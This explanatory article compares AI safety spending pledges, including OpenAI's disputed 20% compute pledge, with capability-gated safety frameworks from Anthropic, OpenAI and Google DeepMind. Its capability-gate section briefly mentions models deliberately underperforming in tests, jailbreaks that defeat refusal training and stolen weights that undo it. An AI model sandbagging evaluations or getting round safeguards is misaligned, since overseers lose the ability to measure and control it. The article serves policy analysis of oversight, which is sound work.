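# Capability thresholds and safety budgets: two kinds of AI safety commitment

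## What a safety commitment can fix: spending, safeguards or results

An AI safety commitment is a promise by an AI company to limit the dangers its models pose. Companies have made most of these promises voluntarily, and legislators have tried to write similar duties into law. The commitments concern severe dangers, such as a model helping a novice make a biological weapon or making large cyberattacks much easier.

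Under a spending pledge, a developer promises to devote a stated amount or share of its money, computing power or staff to safety. Under a capability gate, it promises not to deploy or continue developing a model whose dangerous abilities cross a defined level until matching protections are in place. These commitments are usually called "input-based" and "outcome-based" respectively, but both labels are slightly inaccurate, because spending can play a quite different role in a rule and an ability is not yet an outcome.

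### From money to harm

Money and computing power pay for safety work, meaning researchers' time and the experiments they run. Some of that work produces safeguards, the measures that reduce the risk from a capable model: training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering and monitoring its use, restricting who has access, and protecting its weights (the numbers that training produces, and that amount to the model itself) from theft. Safeguards lower risk, which Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, define as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Harm comes last, and it depends on much that no developer controls, such as whether anyone with a laboratory tries to build a weapon at all. In short:

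money and computing power → safety work → safeguards → risk → harm

Any of these links can fail. A developer worried about biological weapons might fund a team for two years and get no working filter. Or the filter might work in the company's own tests, but users then find a "jailbreak", a pattern of dialogue that gets around it. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, described reliable refusal as an unsolved problem, at least for a model that must still answer ordinary questions. It added that anyone who has the model's weights can undo the refusal training, so even a jailbreak-proof model offers no protection once its weights are stolen.

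A spending pledge fixes how much a developer spends on safety. The safeguards and results that follow depend on the developer's judgement and on luck in research. A capability gate fixes the safeguards and leaves the budget open, so a developer that can build adequate protection cheaply has kept its promise. A developer could also commit to results, by promising to keep the estimated probability of a catastrophe under some figure or to pay for whatever damage its models cause.

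This chain leaves out the model's capability because capability comes from the much larger sums spent on making the model more able, not from safety spending. A capability gate ties capability, which raises risk, to the safeguards that reduce it. The developer measures the model's capability and, if it is high enough, must provide the safeguards.

### Trigger and obligation

Every commitment has a trigger, the condition that activates it, and an obligation, what the developer must then do. The Carnegie Endowment primer states the gate in its simplest form, the "if-then commitment": "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays deployment, development or both.

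The primer works through one example. The trigger, which it calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively, well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The developer may deploy such a model only if determined users reliably cannot extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it.

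A trigger of this sort is measured with a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do something harmful. In the ideal test, evaluators would give people without relevant training the model and some basic equipment, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group that has only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so evaluators substitute harmless laboratory tasks or, more often, sets of questions much easier than the real task, reasoning that a model that fails the easy version would also fail the hard one.

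A spending pledge applies from the day it is made, whatever the models can do, and costs the same whether or not the signatory believes danger is imminent. A capability threshold requires safeguards only once a model reaches it, so the expected cost depends on when the signatory thinks that will happen. The Carnegie Endowment primer presents this as a political attraction, because people who expect dangerous capabilities soon can expect safeguards soon, while people who expect them late or never can sign the same document and expect to pay for little more than testing. But signatories can then disagree about whether a model has reached the threshold.

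The terminology is unsettled. Schuett and colleagues define a threshold as a predefined point above which additional mitigations become necessary, but their definition of a capability threshold covers both a level of ability and the mitigations adequate to it. They concede that this may confuse readers, since others use the term for the level of ability alone. The narrower sense is more useful because it separates the trigger (the capability threshold) from the obligation (the safeguards). It also makes it easier to see what is special about a "red line", which Schuett and colleagues define as a capability that is unacceptable regardless of mitigations.

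### Two meanings of "input-based"

A spending pledge is input-based in its obligation. Other rules are input-based in their trigger, and they have little to do with safety budgets.

The best-known example is California's Senate Bill 1047, which the state's governor vetoed in September 2024. The bill set a compute threshold, covering only models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. An amendment added that the computing power used in training had to cost at least $100 million. Developers of such models would have had to submit safety plans and take reasonable care against "critical harms", meaning mass casualties or damage above $500 million. The bill did not require anyone to devote computing power to safety research.

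The argument for using compute as a trigger is that it can be measured and that models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable, though this tendency is loose. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, notes in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that better algorithms may produce high-risk systems with less compute than once thought necessary, and that large models may have only benign abilities. It recommends using compute at most as a first filter to pick out models for closer inspection. The 166 experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues in autumn 2024 were divided over what role compute thresholds should play, but widely agreed that compute alone should not determine whether a system poses an unacceptable risk.

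Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, support the objection with an example. In the same month as the veto, OpenAI released o1, a model that improved by "thinking" longer before it answered, and a much smaller version, o1-mini, which could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. In their view, the bill would almost certainly not have covered o1-mini. They also list questions that a legislature would have to settle before anyone could count training compute, such as whether to include the compute that generated synthetic training data and how to treat a training run that crashed and had to restart from an earlier point.

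Their alternative bases regulation on the company instead of the model. Under their sample text, a law would apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of advanced, general-purpose AI. They compare this with finance, where an institution's duties often depend on its size, and contrast it with medicines, where regulators approve each drug. They think AI developers resemble banks, whose products change quickly and can become dangerous because of a failure elsewhere in the bank, whereas a pill mostly stays as safe as it was when it shipped.

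This entity-based trigger is also a spending figure, so it is easy to confuse with a spending pledge. But it covers a company that spends $2 billion on more powerful models and nothing on safety, and not a small laboratory that spends half of a modest budget on safety. Ball and Ramakrishnan use spending to find the companies worth regulating and deliberately leave open what those companies should then have to do.

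They have another reason for not using dangerous capabilities to trigger a law, and it also applies to capability gates. If a company comes under the law only when it discovers that its model is dangerous, it has a reason not to look. This incentive is weaker if the developer must run the tests anyway and only the safeguards depend on the result. The developer then cannot avoid the safeguards by declining to test, though it can still test half-heartedly.

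| Commitment or rule | Trigger | Obligation |
|---|---|---|
| Spending pledge | None | Spend a stated amount or share on safety |
| Capability gate | A model's measured ability crosses a threshold | Have matching safeguards in place, or hold the model back |
| Senate Bill 1047 (vetoed) | Training compute above 10²⁶ operations, at a cost of at least $100 million | Submit a safety plan; take reasonable care against critical harms |
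| Entity-based rule, in the sample text of Ball and Ramakrishnan | The company spends over $1 billion a year on advanced AI | Left open |
| Liability | Harm occurs | Pay for it |

### What counts as an outcome

In the strict sense, an outcome is something that happens in the world, such as an epidemic, a blackout or a theft, while a capability is a property of a model. A model able to design a pathogen may sit on a guarded server and hurt nobody. But a model with no catastrophic ability may run inside thousands of businesses, and Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that an attack that makes it malfunction could do great damage.

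The Frontier Model Forum brief is careful about this and calls capabilities "an indirect proxy for risk". It ranks the available triggers by how close they come to harm and how hard they are to measure. Compute is the easiest to measure and the furthest away. Risk thresholds, which state an acceptable probability and severity of harm, link most directly to effects on society. Aviation has them, in the form of a permitted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but aviation also has decades of accident data and well-understood ways in which aircraft fail. AI developers have neither. Capability thresholds lie between compute and risk, and the brief defends them as an effective compromise, one that most safety frameworks had adopted by early 2025. (A safety framework is the published document in which a developer sets out its thresholds, evaluations and safeguards.)

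The brief reserves the phrase "outcome-based thresholds" for a different method, in which a developer starts with results it regards as intolerable, writes threat scenarios for how someone might use a model to cause them, and tests whether its own model could uniquely enable one of those scenarios. The brief cites Meta's February 2025 framework. The developer still acts before any outcome occurs, and uses the outcome to decide what to test for. Specialists in regulation use "outcome-based" even more strictly. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, part of a 2018 study of safety rules for hazardous industries in the United States, groups "outcome-based regulation" with liability and with general duties such as keeping a workplace free of recognised hazards.

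So a capability gate is outcome-based only compared with a spending pledge. It depends on a measured quantity that people believe is connected to the harm, and that is closer to the harm than spending is.

### Rules on means, performance and management

Regulators of factories and food had to decide where in such a chain to intervene long before AI developers did. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which they apply. A rule on means prescribes an action or a technology, such as putting up a hazard warning sign in certain colours. A performance rule prescribes a result, such as everyone being able to get out of a building within a set time, and leaves the method to the firm. A management rule prescribes planning. For example, since the late 1990s American meat processors have had to identify the points in production where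 they can control contamination, set their own limit for each, monitor it, and correct the process when it goes over.

In their analysis, performance rules work where the government can measure the result, or a well-correlated proxy for it, at reasonable cost. Rules on means work where firms are similar and their technology is stable, so that one prescription suits them all. The case for management rules is strongest where neither condition holds.

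Inputs can sometimes stand in for outputs, as a footnote in the same article suggests. For example, a plant's inputs give a good estimate of its carbon dioxide emissions without a detector on every chimney. A spending pledge would work equally well if a given sum spent on safety reduced risk by a predictable amount, but no such conversion rate exists. The pledge resembles a loose rule on means, since it fixes the amount of an activity but not its content.

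A capability gate combines these types. Its trigger is a proxy measure of performance, so it works only if it meets Coglianese and Lazer's two conditions for proxies, which are that the proxy correlates well with the harm and is affordable to measure. The gate may require a result (a determined user fails to get the advice) or a means (a particular security control). The framework around it resembles management regulation, because the developer itself identifies the hazards, sets the limits and plans the response.

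Coglianese has since argued that general-purpose AI is another case where performance rules work poorly. In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) imagine a restaurant that uses a language model to relay orders to the kitchen, then lets the same model answer questions about life-threatening allergies. A test that was adequate for relaying orders misses the danger in answering allergy questions, and no regulator can list every use in advance. In a companion article, *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) accept performance tests for narrow products. An AI-assisted car brake, for example, can face the same test as any other brake. They expect much more difficulty with general-purpose models, and they prefer management rules with continuing human oversight.

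Their argument counts against certifying a general model as safe for every use. It applies less to capability gates, which cover only a short list of catastrophic abilities, though even these are hard to measure. Coglianese and Crum also think regulators will mostly have to get firms to set their own performance standards, which is close to what a safety framework does.

The comparison is limited because the National Academies define a regulation as a binding command, while most AI safety commitments bind only the company that wrote them. Coglianese and Lazer describe what may be the nearest precedent, a Massachusetts law that required firms to draw up plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow those plans.

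Both kinds of AI safety commitment emerged within a few months in 2023. In July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, pledged a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to safety research. In September its competitor Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a capability gate. In October a group of prominent AI researchers proposed that developers spend at least a third of their research and development budgets on safety and ethical use.

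## Spending pledges: how they work and where they fail

The main argument for fixing a safety budget in advance is that research on an unsolved problem can take years, so a developer needs to fund it before a model turns out to be dangerous. If nobody knows how to build the safeguards by the time a capability gate requires them, the developer can only hold the model back.

A fixed safety budget also doesn't depend on reliable tests of what an AI system can do. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) warn in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* that such tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but cannot reliably rule one out.

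The third advantage is that a public promise covering several years should spare a safety team from repeatedly competing with product teams inside the company for the same chips. The team has to win its share again each time managers redo the budget, which happened every quarter at OpenAI, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, a Fortune magazine investigation (Kahn, 2024).

### The value of starting early

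The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, has built a model in which early safety research is worth more than late research. An AI company divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers during an 18-month "takeoff", in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the top human experts. Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, S, which scales down the monthly risk of losing control of the technology:

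monthly risk = danger at the current stage of development × e^(−S)

Adding log 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the risk in every later month, so the earlier knowledge is gained, the longer it reduces risk. Knowledge gained in the second month reduces risk for sixteen months, compared with one month for knowledge gained in the seventeenth. Computing power for customers also becomes more valuable as the models improve. For both reasons, the best plan in Gan's baseline has the highest ratio of safety research to customer use at the start.

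Learning increases less than proportionally with spending. Gan assumes that half of the learning needs no dedicated computing power, for example because it comes from studying models already in use, and that the other half grows with the square root of safety's share. Doubling the share from 5% to 10% therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and nearly tripling it to 14.8% speeds it up by about 36%. Still, with the extra spending concentrated early, the probability of catastrophe in the model falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the starting risk is lower.

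Gan takes the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and describes the results as conditional on its judgements, so these figures are not forecasts. The argument for starting early depends less on the numbers, but it holds only if safety knowledge stays useful as models change, which is also an assumption of the baseline.

A pledge usually leaves open who gives up the computing power. In Gan's model, taking it from customers reduces their service but keeps new models on schedule. Taking it from capability research delays new models, which gives safety researchers more time before each new level of ability, but customers then wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research would eventually release. If customers could use all of those chips at once, taking computing power from customers removes more risk per unit of lost service (0.084 against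 0.062 on the model's scale of cumulative risk). If they could use none of them, taking it from capability research removes more, at 0.111.

One of Gan's results favours a simple pledge to devote a constant share to safety. Making that commitment before anyone knows how safety research will work sacrifices little, unless the safety work also advances capability. But Gan assumes that a regulator can see what each chip is doing and enforce the split, and that the company has no aims of its own. Those conditions have not held for the pledges and proposals made so far.

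### A third of the research budget

In the most ambitious proposal, Bengio and colleagues asked major technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. Their paper came out in October 2023, a week before an international summit on AI safety in Britain (Carrier Management, 2023). Its signatories included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. *Science* published the paper in May 2024.

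Their main reason was that making models larger does not by itself solve safety problems. Developers can make models more capable by training larger ones with more computing power, whereas problems such as supervising a system that produces false but convincing answers need separate research, and perhaps breakthroughs. Yet by the estimates they cite, only 1% to 3% of AI publications concerned safety. Without progress on safety, developers would have to choose between releasing unsafe systems and falling behind less cautious competitors. The authors also thought that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early, and pointed to the decades it took to acknowledge and confront climate change.

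The paper justifies the fraction by the stakes and describes it as comparable to what companies spend on capabilities, but does not derive it from an estimate of how much research the problems need. The fraction is therefore better read as a statement of priority. The paper also asks companies for if-then commitments.

An enforceable spending pledge has to specify five things: the base (a budget, a stock of computing power or a number of staff), the share, the period, what counts as safety, and who checks. The one-third proposal specifies a base and a share. Its list of safety research is broad and includes understanding the inner workings of models, making them robust in unfamiliar situations, reducing bias, testing for dangerous abilities and defending society against AI-enabled attacks. A company could put much of its ordinary quality control under those headings. The proposal doesn't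 specify a period or who would check the accounts.

It also matters whether a pledge sets aside a share of the total budget or a share of computing power, because research projects need different resources. A project that trains many experimental models needs chips, while a theoretical one mostly needs people. The safety team can spend a share of the budget on whichever it lacks, but a share of computing power helps only projects that can use it.

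### OpenAI's fifth

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to find out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and gave itself four years to solve the problem. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, led the team with Jan Leike, the company's head of alignment (research on making AI systems follow human intentions). They planned to build an automated researcher of roughly human ability and run it on vast amounts of computing power, so a promise of computing power suited the plan.

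OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) states the promise in two ways. At the top, the company announces the new team and dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it dedicates "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to solving superintelligence alignment. It calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but says it expects many teams to contribute.

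A hurried reader can misread the second version. "To date" means the share is taken from the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, while "over the next four years" is the period in which it will spend that share. The South China Morning Post combined the phrases, reporting a fifth of the computing power the company "has secured over the next four years". Leike encouraged the generous reading when he wrote, in a post quoted in AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023), that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

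The pledge operated as a budget for less than a year, if at all. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people and reassigned those who remained. About half a dozen people familiar with the team then told Kahn that it had never received anything close to 20% of the computing power secured as of July 2023. They said it had a much smaller allocation in the regular budget, and that senior managers routinely refused its requests for "flex" compute, extra capacity for projects that came up between budget rounds. The sources named Bob McGrew, then vice president of research, as the executive who conveyed the refusals, and said that Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, had a part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not reply to Fortune's questions.

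All of these sources were anonymous because they feared for their jobs or for their shares in the company, which at the time required departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it. Five said that the shortage worsened after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and then lost his influence as Altman returned, but another said that the team had lacked computing power from the beginning. Leike supported the general complaint under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that its research had become harder and harder, though he did not give a percentage.

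The trouble began before the boardroom conflict, so it can't be put down to that unusual quarrel alone. Both accounts describe a team whose budget depended on the goodwill of senior managers, and the sources said that only Sutskever had enough standing in the company to argue successfully for the team's share. The pledge was meant, among other things, to protect the team from that kind of bargaining.

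In the summer of 2024, OpenAI wrote to a group of United States senators that it had committed at least 20% of the computing resources it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It said that it had always meant this for safety work across the company, not for one team, and that it was still keeping the commitment.

The original announcement supports part of this, since OpenAI said from the start that other teams would contribute. But it does not support the change of purpose, because it promised the 20% for superintelligence alignment and described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make products such as ChatGPT safe. If OpenAI may count those efforts towards the 20%, it can keep the promise without any new research. The letter also replaced "four years" with an unspecified period.

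A more specific number appeared in 2026 in a New Yorker investigation of OpenAI. According to Tech Brew's summary, the Superalignment team received only about 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. Tech Brew does not say who supplied the figure. Because hardware varies in age, two teams with the same number of chips may not have equal resources.

### One promise, four budgets

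One of Kahn's sources said managers never told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% in each of the first three years and the bulk in the last. Part of the confusion comes from the word "compute", which can mean either chips or the work they do. A company that sets aside a fifth of its chips for four years gives up a fifth of their output every year, but if it sets aside a fifth of one year's output and spreads that over four years, it gives up only 5% a year.

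Suppose that the compute secured by July 2023 could do 100 units of work a year, and that OpenAI's total then tripled annually. This growth rate is an assumption, but it seems reasonable because Bengio and colleagues reported that investment in training the most advanced models was tripling each year. OpenAI's total would be 100 units in the first year, then 300, 900 and 2,700, or 4,000 over four years. The table shows the units owed to safety each year under four readings of the pledge, with their share of that year's total in brackets.

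| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units, spread evenly | 5 (5%) | 5 (1.7%) | 5 (0.6%) | 5 (0.2%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| 20 units, mostly in the last year | 1 (1%) | 1 (0.3%) | 1 (0.1%) | 17 (0.6%) | 20 (0.5%) |
| A fifth of the 2023 chips, every year | 20 (20%) | 20 (6.7%) | 20 (2.2%) | 20 (0.7%) | 80 (2%) |
| A fifth of all compute, as it grows | 20 (20%) | 60 (20%) | 180 (20%) | 540 (20%) | 800 (20%) |

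The most generous reading requires forty times as much as the least generous. Under the first three readings, safety's share falls below 1% by the fourth year even if the company pays every unit on time, because the company fixed the amount in 2023 while its other spending kept growing. Faster growth shrinks the share further. Gan notes that Anthropic's spending on compute doubled about every six months between mid-2025 and mid-2026, a fourfold rise. At that rate, the evenly spread pledge would make up less than 0.1% of the total in its last year.

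The meaning of the New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% also depends on which total it refers to. If it refers to the compute of July 2023, the team received less than half of what an even schedule required. If it refers to a total that had since tripled, the team received 3 to 6 units, about what an even schedule required. If the pledge allows back-loading, OpenAI has until July 2027 to deliver most of the 20 units. The reporting gives good reason to think that the team received far less than the announcement led people to expect, but the pledge is worded so loosely that the reporting does not establish that OpenAI literally broke it.

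Better drafting could remove most of these ambiguities. A company could promise a fixed percentage of all the compute it uses, calculated each quarter, with an annual minimum and a rule about hardware quality, but it would still have to say what the compute is for.

### What counts as safety work

Much safety work also improves the product. In its 2023 announcement, OpenAI listed reinforcement learning from human feedback among its existing alignment techniques. People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. The same training makes a chatbot follow instructions, which makes it worth paying for. A company that wanted to reach a 20% target could count the whole cost as safety spending.

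In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues tested how much safety and capability overlap. They combined many language models' results on general tests into a single capability score, then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks tracked it. Many did so closely, including scores on a well-known test of whether models repeat common falsehoods. A developer could therefore report progress on such a benchmark just by training a larger model. Scores on other benchmarks did not rise with capability, and the paper argues that safety research should concentrate on the kinds of properties these benchmarks measure. However, the method classifies benchmarks rather than the projects that a safety budget funds. A project may also serve both purposes, since better methods for supervising a model can make it safer and more useful.

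Some safety research also speeds up capability, which weakens Gan's case for a constant share because it changes how much a developer gives up by following the rule. Gan adds that an outsider can detect and count computing power, and a cloud provider can see whether a job is training a model or serving customers, but it is harder to tell safety research from capability research.

People inside a company may also disagree about what counts as safety work. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote of the need for rigorous testing and for "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on controlling future ones. Both can reasonably be called safety work, but a company would probably pay for the testing even without a pledge, because its next product has a deadline and customers waiting.

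By 2026 at least one developer had started to publish the share of its compute that went to safety. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation as one of three measures that the company wants the public to be able to follow. In a sample week in July 2026, about 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety. For research carried out by AI systems themselves, the share was about 12%. According to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*, Anthropic counted work as capability if it advanced safety and capability equally, a stricter rule than it had to use.

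That rule makes the 6% more credible, but harder to compare with any other figure. A rival that counted half of such work, or all of it, as safety would report a higher percentage for the same research. The 6% also can't be compared directly with the proposed third, which concerns money and covers a much longer list of activities. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports Anthropic's warning that compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research depends more on human expertise. And the company chose and measured a single week, which may not be typical of the year.

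A prospectus for a public share sale would be a natural place for a firmer figure, since investors can sue over misleading statements in it. Anthropic gave none in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It told investors that the returns on its safety investments were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers. The version that Anthropic filed publicly in October did disclose total computing and infrastructure expenses of $8.95 billion for the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*.

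If the July week was typical, the two disclosures together imply a ceiling of roughly $540 million for the six months, which is 6% of the entire $8.95 billion. The real figure would be lower, because some of that money paid for serving customers rather than for research. Salaries, which may be the larger cost in some kinds of safety research, would be extra.

Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measures of this kind, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors. They could check whether the company applied its counting rule correctly. Whether the rule is sensible would remain a matter of judgement. Companies would also have to agree on a rule before anyone could compare them.

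### India's experience with a mandatory share

A legal minimum is the obvious remedy for a pledge that a company can reinterpret, and India has tried one for corporate social spending. Its Companies Act of 2013 requires large firms to spend at least 2% of their average net profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education and health. The law applies to firms with a net worth of at least 5 billion rupees, turnover of at least 10 billion, or net profit of at least 50 million.

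The drafters addressed two of the problems with OpenAI's pledge. Required spending rises and falls with the firm's profits, so growth does not shrink the share. The law also lists eligible causes, and its rules exclude activities in the firm's normal course of business. Enforcement was weak at first, because a firm that spent less than 2% only had to explain why in its annual report. Later amendments required firms to hand over the money they had failed to spend.

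Dharmapala and Khanna, in *The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (2018), studied the early years of the rule. They compared firms covered by the law with firms below its thresholds, before and after it took effect, so that changes affecting all Indian companies would not distort the result. Spending rose substantially among the covered firms, even though they could still explain a shortfall instead of spending the money. Firms that had been spending less than 2% increased their spending, but those already above 2% reduced theirs.

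A minimum can therefore also become a target. A plausible explanation is that voluntary generosity had made a firm stand out, and that exceeding the proper amount earned less credit once the law named one. The study measured spending, not whether the additional money did much for education or health.

The comparison with AI is loose, because it is much easier to separate a school from a steel company's ordinary business than to separate safety research from an AI laboratory's other work. India's exclusion of normal business would be hard to apply to a technique that makes a model both safer and easier to sell. The response of the generous firms may apply to AI more readily. Gan reports that the AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for safety research. If a legislature set the minimum at, say, 5% of research compute, Anthropic would already comply by its own figures, and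 the Indian result suggests that it might feel less pressure to stay above the minimum.

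## How a capability gate decides whether a model may be deployed

A developer with a capability gate has to decide whether each new model is dangerous and whether the protections around it are good enough, but not which research counts as safety work. Its safety framework sets out in advance how it will make these decisions.

Two frameworks from spring 2025 show the procedure, and the steps are much the same in both. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) belongs to the policy's second version, which the company adopted in October 2024 and rewrote in February 2026. It gives much of the authority to a Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying it out. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff makes recommendations to "OpenAI Leadership", meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive names.

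| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides at Anthropic | Who decides at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat model and threshold | Research and expert advice on how people could use a model to cause severe harm | A level of ability at which safeguards become due | Board of directors, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
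| Evaluation | The model, including versions that rarely refuse requests | A report on its capabilities | The Responsible Scaling Officer can order a full assessment | The Safety Advisory Group can order deeper tests |
| Determination | The capability report | A decision on which side of the threshold the model lies | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Safety Advisory Group, subject to leadership |
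| Safeguards | Protections, with evidence that they work | A safeguards report and a decision on whether they suffice | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Leadership, on the advice of the Safety Advisory Group |
| Deployment | Both reports | Deploy, restrict or hold | The same two officers, who share the decision with the board before going ahead | Leadership; the board can reverse the decision |

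### From a threat to a threshold

A threat model describes who might use an AI model to do harm, by what route, and which steps they could not manage without the model. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It closely tracks only capabilities that it can measure and that could plausibly lead to such harm. The harm must also be new, meaning that nobody could have caused it as cheaply or on the same scale with the tools of 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

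Under these conditions, a gate protects only against dangers for which someone has already worked out a route to harm and a test. In 2025 OpenAI removed political persuasion from its framework because it did not meet the conditions. The company also moved nuclear weapons to a list for further research, partly because it cannot fully study their design outside a classified setting. Anthropic had no threshold for cyberattacks at that time, only a promise to investigate them and consider limits on access.

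The threshold is then the ability that would open the route. Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, CBRN-3, is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them. The higher threshold, CBRN-4, is the ability to substantially advance the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic also has two thresholds for automated AI research. A model reaches the lower one when it can do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, and the higher one when it can dramatically speed up AI progress.

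OpenAI divides each category into High and Critical. High capability makes existing kinds of attack significantly more likely or more frequent, while Critical capability makes an unprecedented kind of attack possible. In biology, for example, a High model gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. A Critical model lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the whole engineering process without a human.

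The help a model gives an attacker has to be measured against a baseline. Anthropic compares a would-be attacker who has the model with one who has only the online resources of 2023, and assumes that both have funding, up to a year to work and no specialist training. OpenAI's baseline is the tools available in 2021. Fixing the year matters because a developer that compared each model only with the previous one could approve a long series of models that each added a little danger, even if the total increase was large.

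Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. To set them, it identifies the main foreseeable routes to severe harm and the smallest set of abilities a model would need for each. In the September 2025 version of its framework, the level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refers to help that would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. This wording is closer to a risk threshold than Anthropic's, because the assessor has to estimate the resulting harm as well as the model's abilities.

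Google DeepMind published the current version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, version 3.1, in April 2026. It keeps the critical levels and adds "tracked capability levels" in some domains. An outside commentary, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the addition but calls the new governance section thin and says the framework as a whole still depends on the company's own judgement.

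### Testing with a margin

Full testing is slow, so neither company puts every model through it. Anthropic first checks whether a model is "notably more capable" than the last one it tested fully. A model qualifies if it has gained at least fourfold in effective compute, a measure that counts better algorithms as well as more computation, or if six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and prompting have accumulated. OpenAI runs automated tests on every model that the framework covers, each with a score set in advance as a warning sign. If the Safety Advisory Group wants more evidence, it can ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or several days of probing by outside experts.

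Evaluators often test a different version of the model from the one customers will use. Attackers may find a jailbreak or steal the weights, so Anthropic tests versions without refusal training and gives them the tools and expert prompting that a realistic attacker could obtain. OpenAI does much the same, and it also treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, since people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release.

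A developer therefore needs a margin between the test result and the threshold. Anthropic has to show that the model is unlikely to reach the threshold unless there are surprising advances in techniques that a moderately resourced group could use. It also informally forecasts how far the scores will rise before the next full round of tests. Its original 2023 policy set a sixfold margin, but the company dropped the number in 2024 because it considered the science of evaluation too immature to determine the right size. Since then, it has argued for the margin in each capability report.

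### Ruling out as the default

If tests don't settle whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, the decision depends on who has the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's policy, the company must make an affirmative case that the model is far enough below the threshold. If it cannot, it acts as though the model had crossed. In a footnote, the company anticipates that there may be a substantial period when models are not demonstrably close to a threshold but it cannot rule out the danger.

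OpenAI's framework contains no such general presumption. If a model stays below the warning scores on the automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it lacks High capability. Otherwise, the group weighs all the evidence or asks for more. An ambiguous result therefore leads to safeguards at Anthropic, but to further study or a judgement call at OpenAI. Two other provisions narrow this difference. OpenAI starts work on safeguards once a model appears likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for the formal determination. And if a model may be deliberately underperforming in tests, OpenAI must either work around the problem or use a cautious upper estimate of the model's ability.

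At both companies, the chief executive, who is also responsible for the product's commercial success, has a decisive say in whether a model is deployed. Anthropic's policy requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to send a decision to deploy, with the report and any feedback on it, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body. Neither the board nor the Trust has to approve the decision. OpenAI's leadership can act without the Safety Advisory Group, but a board committee oversees the process and the board can overturn the result.

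### Deploy, restrict or hold

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels. ASL-2 is the baseline, with refusal training, automated detection of misuse and defences against opportunistic thieves. A model needs ASL-3 if it reaches CBRN-3 or if the company cannot rule out that it does. The ASL-3 deployment standard requires protections that withstand persistent attempts at misuse. The ASL-3 security standard requires strong protection of the weights against most attackers, including criminal gangs, terrorists and corporate spies, but not against a state that specifically targets the company.

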